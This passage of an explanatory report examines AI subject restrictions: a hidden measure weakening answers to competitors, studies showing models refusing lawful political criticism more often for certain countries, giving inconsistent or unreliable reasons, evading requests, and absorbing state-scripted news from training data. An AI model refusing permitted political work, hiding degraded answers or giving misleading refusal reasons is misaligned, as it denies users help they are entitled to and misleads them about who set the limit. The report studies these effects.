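The visible version leaves little basis for a deception claim, because each fallback comes with a notice. A company that builds on the API would be mainly responsible if it didn't pass the notice on to its own users.

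### The missing facts

Most of the competition claims depend on a market that nobody has defined. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic sells 40 of the 100 units of access to leading closed models, a 40% share. If buyers regard open-weight models as good substitutes and use another 60 units of those, its share falls to 25%. If the relevant market is only difficult programming work, and Anthropic sells 40 of the 50 units used for it, its share is 80%. The same company could be a monopolist or an ordinary competitor, depending on which products customers would switch to.

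Fable 5 may have been hard to replace at launch. Anthropic's head of product management told Goldman that it scored 10 to 20 points above Opus 4.8 and other leading models. Legion, which makes software for lawyers, called losing Anthropic's models during the export controls an "existential" harm when it sued the US government, according to The Next Web (2026). But a lead at launch can disappear in months, and a company asking a court for urgent help has an incentive to stress its dependence on a supplier.

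The table applies each claim to both versions of the measure.

| Claim | Hidden version | Visible version | Main missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to deal (US) | Weak | Weak | Anthropic's market share, and any sacrifice of profit |
| Deception that protects a monopoly (US) | Possible, but only with monopoly power | Very weak | Market share, and whether rivals relied on weakened answers |
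| Agreement between developers (US) | No sign of one covering this restriction | No sign of one | Private communications between the companies |
| Abuse of dominance (EU) | Fairly strong if Anthropic is dominant | Arguable if Anthropic is dominant | Market share, substitutes and effect on competition |
| Consumer deception | The strongest claim | Weak | What buyers understood, and how much worse the answers were |

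The effects on rivals are just as uncertain. Anthropic hasn't published how many competitors the measure affected or how much it slowed them. Its own records would be the best evidence of the hidden version's effects, but the conversations from June may no longer exist unless Anthropic kept them beyond the usual 30 days.

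## Can the same methods suppress political subjects?

A developer could train a classifier to detect political subjects in the same way as one that detects material about viruses or hacking. For example, the developer could replace Anthropic's rules about chemical weapons with rules about protests or a head of state.

In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) raise this objection to alignment methods in general, the techniques developers use to make a model behave as they intend. They argue that safety researchers are unintentionally building "a Censor's Toolkit", and they compare the stages at which a developer can intervene.

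| Stage | Access needed | Computing cost | Expertise | Ease of change | Depth of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | The pretraining pipeline | Very high | High | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| Runtime control, such as classifiers and added instructions | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

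Changing a training-data filter is expensive because the developer has to pretrain the model again. A government that wants to suppress a topic quickly would therefore demand a runtime control. To make the restriction last in an open-weight model that people have downloaded, it would have to get the training data filtered.

Ball and Hackemann give examples from every stage. Chinese engineers use lists of forbidden keywords to remove text from training data. China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Suppression can also happen at runtime, as when journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of President Xi Jinping with a refusal. Private owners can use these methods too. Elon Musk's company xAI apparently shifted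 the politics of its model Grok by editing the system prompt, and some of the edits also led Grok to praise Hitler.

China has put several of these methods into a national standard, which Georgetown University's research centre CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Since November 2025, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to filter all their training data and ensure that at least 90% of sampled answers avoid 31 listed risks. The standard builds on an earlier official document with a similar list. Some risks on the earlier list, such as leaks of personal data, would worry regulators anywhere, but CSET's *Translation Snapshot* reports that others concern answers about China's political system and history. A company that follows such a list treats these political answers as a safety problem, just as it does data leaks.

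These examples show that the methods transfer easily from one subject to another, but not that safety research causes censorship. China censored search engines and social media long before chatbots, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply ban a foreign model. But the research probably makes censorship cheaper. Anthropic's weapons classifiers have become far cheaper to run, and a political classifier built the same way would presumably cost as little. Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue, because they think models without safeguards would do serious harm.

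### Ten models and ten governments

American models also refuse political requests from users who don't live under censorship. In March, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust.

The study used seven requests. Two asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. The study applied each request to four targets, such as a leader or the government as a whole, in each of ten jurisdictions. Five of these actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United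 Kingdom and the United States). Each request was repeated five times. The study made 14,000 attempts in total, of which 13,524 produced an answer.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The differences between models were large.

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
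|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models refused 94% of requests involving violence for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. They therefore treated violence much the same in both groups, but their willingness to write criticism depended on the country. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal to write criticism were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The size of that effect is uncertain because the study had only ten jurisdictions, and the 95% interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1.

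Local law can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions, although Taiwan has strong protections for free speech. (The Board's Taiwan figures for the DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models match its overall rates only if it mixed up their labels. The Claude figures are consistent.)

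The refusals took many forms. Llama 4 Maverick often answered only that it couldn't help. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, though the researchers were connecting from Australia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about President Erdogan of Turkey and gave a rule that covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it made all five flyers about President Trump and all five about King Charles. The Board also counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal. It warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of why it refused, so a user who believes them may be wrong about who set the limit.

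Some refusals may reflect concern for the user's safety. The request for a flyer mentioned a protest in the country but not the user's location, so a model could have assumed that she was in Bangkok, where handing out such a flyer can lead to prison. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. But a warning would protect that user without deciding for her, and concern for her safety doesn't explain why a model would cite a general rule that it applies to some leaders and not to others.

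### A model trained on state-scripted news

The Board couldn't determine what caused the differences. One possible cause is the training text, which could carry a government's influence into a model without anyone at the company intending it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a large open collection of web text that developers use for training. About 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions.

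They then trained versions of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its original training data, on up to 64,000 more documents. One version used news articles that the government had scripted. For comparison, a second used unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third used general Chinese web text. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China and compared its answers with the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, each version would give the answer more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

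The other two sets of documents had the same effect, but weaker. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted news documents described it as a democratic country, while the version trained on as many web documents still called it an autocratic state. The scripted news also changed answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing overlaps with the simplified Chinese of the articles. It had less effect in Korean, and some in English.

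Outsiders can't retrain commercial models this way, so Waight and colleagues asked them the same questions in Chinese and English, and had another model judge which answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. The judging model chose the Chinese answer in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT said China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese.

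Chinese text might favour the government for reasons other than state control, so the gap between languages is weaker evidence than the training experiment. The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, models answering in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. These audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, repeated them on current models and found that the effect persists.

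### Absorbed bias and deliberate restriction

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence on commercial models has so far been indirect and unintentional. If they are right, it isn't a subject restriction, because the developer never chose it. To correct it, a company would have to notice the slant and then find better training text, rather than just withdraw a rule it had written.

To separate the two causes, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign developers was much larger, which suggests that Chinese training text was not the main cause of refusals. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions and DeepSeek about 36%, while the foreign models refused between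 0% and 2.8%. The gap between developers shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the Chinese models simply being less capable.

Some of the wrong answers would mislead a user more than a refusal would. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a better controlled test on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. American models refused 22.9%, 0.0% and 0.3%, respectively.

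The American figures help in interpreting the Chinese ones. Moving a request to China raised refusals by 22.9 points in American models and by 62.1 points in Chinese ones. If whatever made the American models cautious had the same effect on the Chinese models, it would leave

62.1 − 22.9 = 39.2 points

for causes specific to the Chinese developers. Chinese law is the obvious candidate, since it requires companies to keep their models from producing content that threatens state power or national unity. Neither study can prove that the law caused the refusals, because Chinese developers also differ from American ones in their data and training choices.

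Liu and colleagues found signs that the restriction had spread beyond its likely target. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerate criticism but suppress attempts to organise people. The Chinese models also refused requests for help with organising more often than other requests, even when the activity supported the government. But they refused 42% of requests for criticism of a government that involved no organising. Three of the four models could distinguish such criticism, correctly identifying it about 95% of the time when asked only to classify the requests. Developers have a reason to restrict too much when they face penalties for allowing too much and few for blocking too much.

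In Chinese, the models evaded 23% of the political requests, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A count of open refusals would miss these evasions.

### Does a shared method make the two uses alike?

Defenders of safety restrictions can accept that the same tools can suppress political subjects and still reject the comparison. They can judge a restriction by how severe the harm is, how narrowly the restriction targets that harm, and whether the developer is open about the restriction. Help with a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths, while human rights law gives political criticism especially strong protection.

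Developers can also block weapons questions without censoring political subjects. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed a Chinese model's political refusals while keeping its refusals of harmful requests. The same method could also add political refusals.

Swapping city names, as Liu and colleagues did, could help check a restriction's scope. Instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous in Shanghai and Atlanta, so a restriction based on danger should treat both requests alike. If a model's answer changes with the name of the government, the restriction is probably based on something other than the stated harm.

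Severity is harder to use as a test because the person who wants the restriction usually decides what counts as severe. Governments describe dissent as a threat to national security, and many of their officials may believe it. Ball and Hackemann try to avoid this problem by defining misuse as any use that violates internationally recognised human rights, or that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. Anthropic's hidden measure in Fable 5 came uncomfortably close to the second description, although it concerned engineering and Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card.

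Fable 5 also shows how quickly a list of restricted subjects can grow. With one release, Anthropic went from blocking a narrow set of weapons topics to restricting most of biology and the building of language models. It later narrowed the biology restriction. Anthropic didn't need approval from any outside body for either decision.

### Which safeguards exist today

No general rule requires developers to show that a subject is dangerous enough before restricting it. Companies publish their own risk thresholds, but they can change these and can also restrict subjects the thresholds don't cover. The EU's AI Act makes developers disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and other EU law prohibits some forms of manipulation. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, but Ball and Hackemann point out that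 it may also protect a company that chooses to slant its model. They add that the Trump administration has pressed companies to change their models, for instance to remove instructions about diversity, and such informal pressure is harder to challenge in court than an order.

Companies are partly open about restrictions. Anthropic now tells Fable users when a classifier hands their request to another model, but the refusals in the Board's study came with unreliable reasons or none. Meta, Google and X publish information about government requests to remove content from their platforms. The Board wants AI companies to do the same for demands that affect a model's answers, at every stage from training onwards, and to tell users which country's restriction influenced a refusal. It found no clear account of how the companies handle such demands now. When Fortune asked about the Board's findings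 and the training experiment in August, Meta declined to comment and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Outside testing works better because researchers can send the same request about two governments to any public model without the company's permission. But such testing is still occasional, and Ball and Hackemann say no standard test yet covers many countries and kinds of information.

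The strongest protection at present is that people can switch to another model. Someone whose flyer Claude refused in March could have got it from Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4 Fast. A skilled user can also download an open-weight model and remove its political refusals. People can remove safeguards against weapons in the same way, so a government that restricted open-weight models to prevent misuse would also weaken a defence against censorship.
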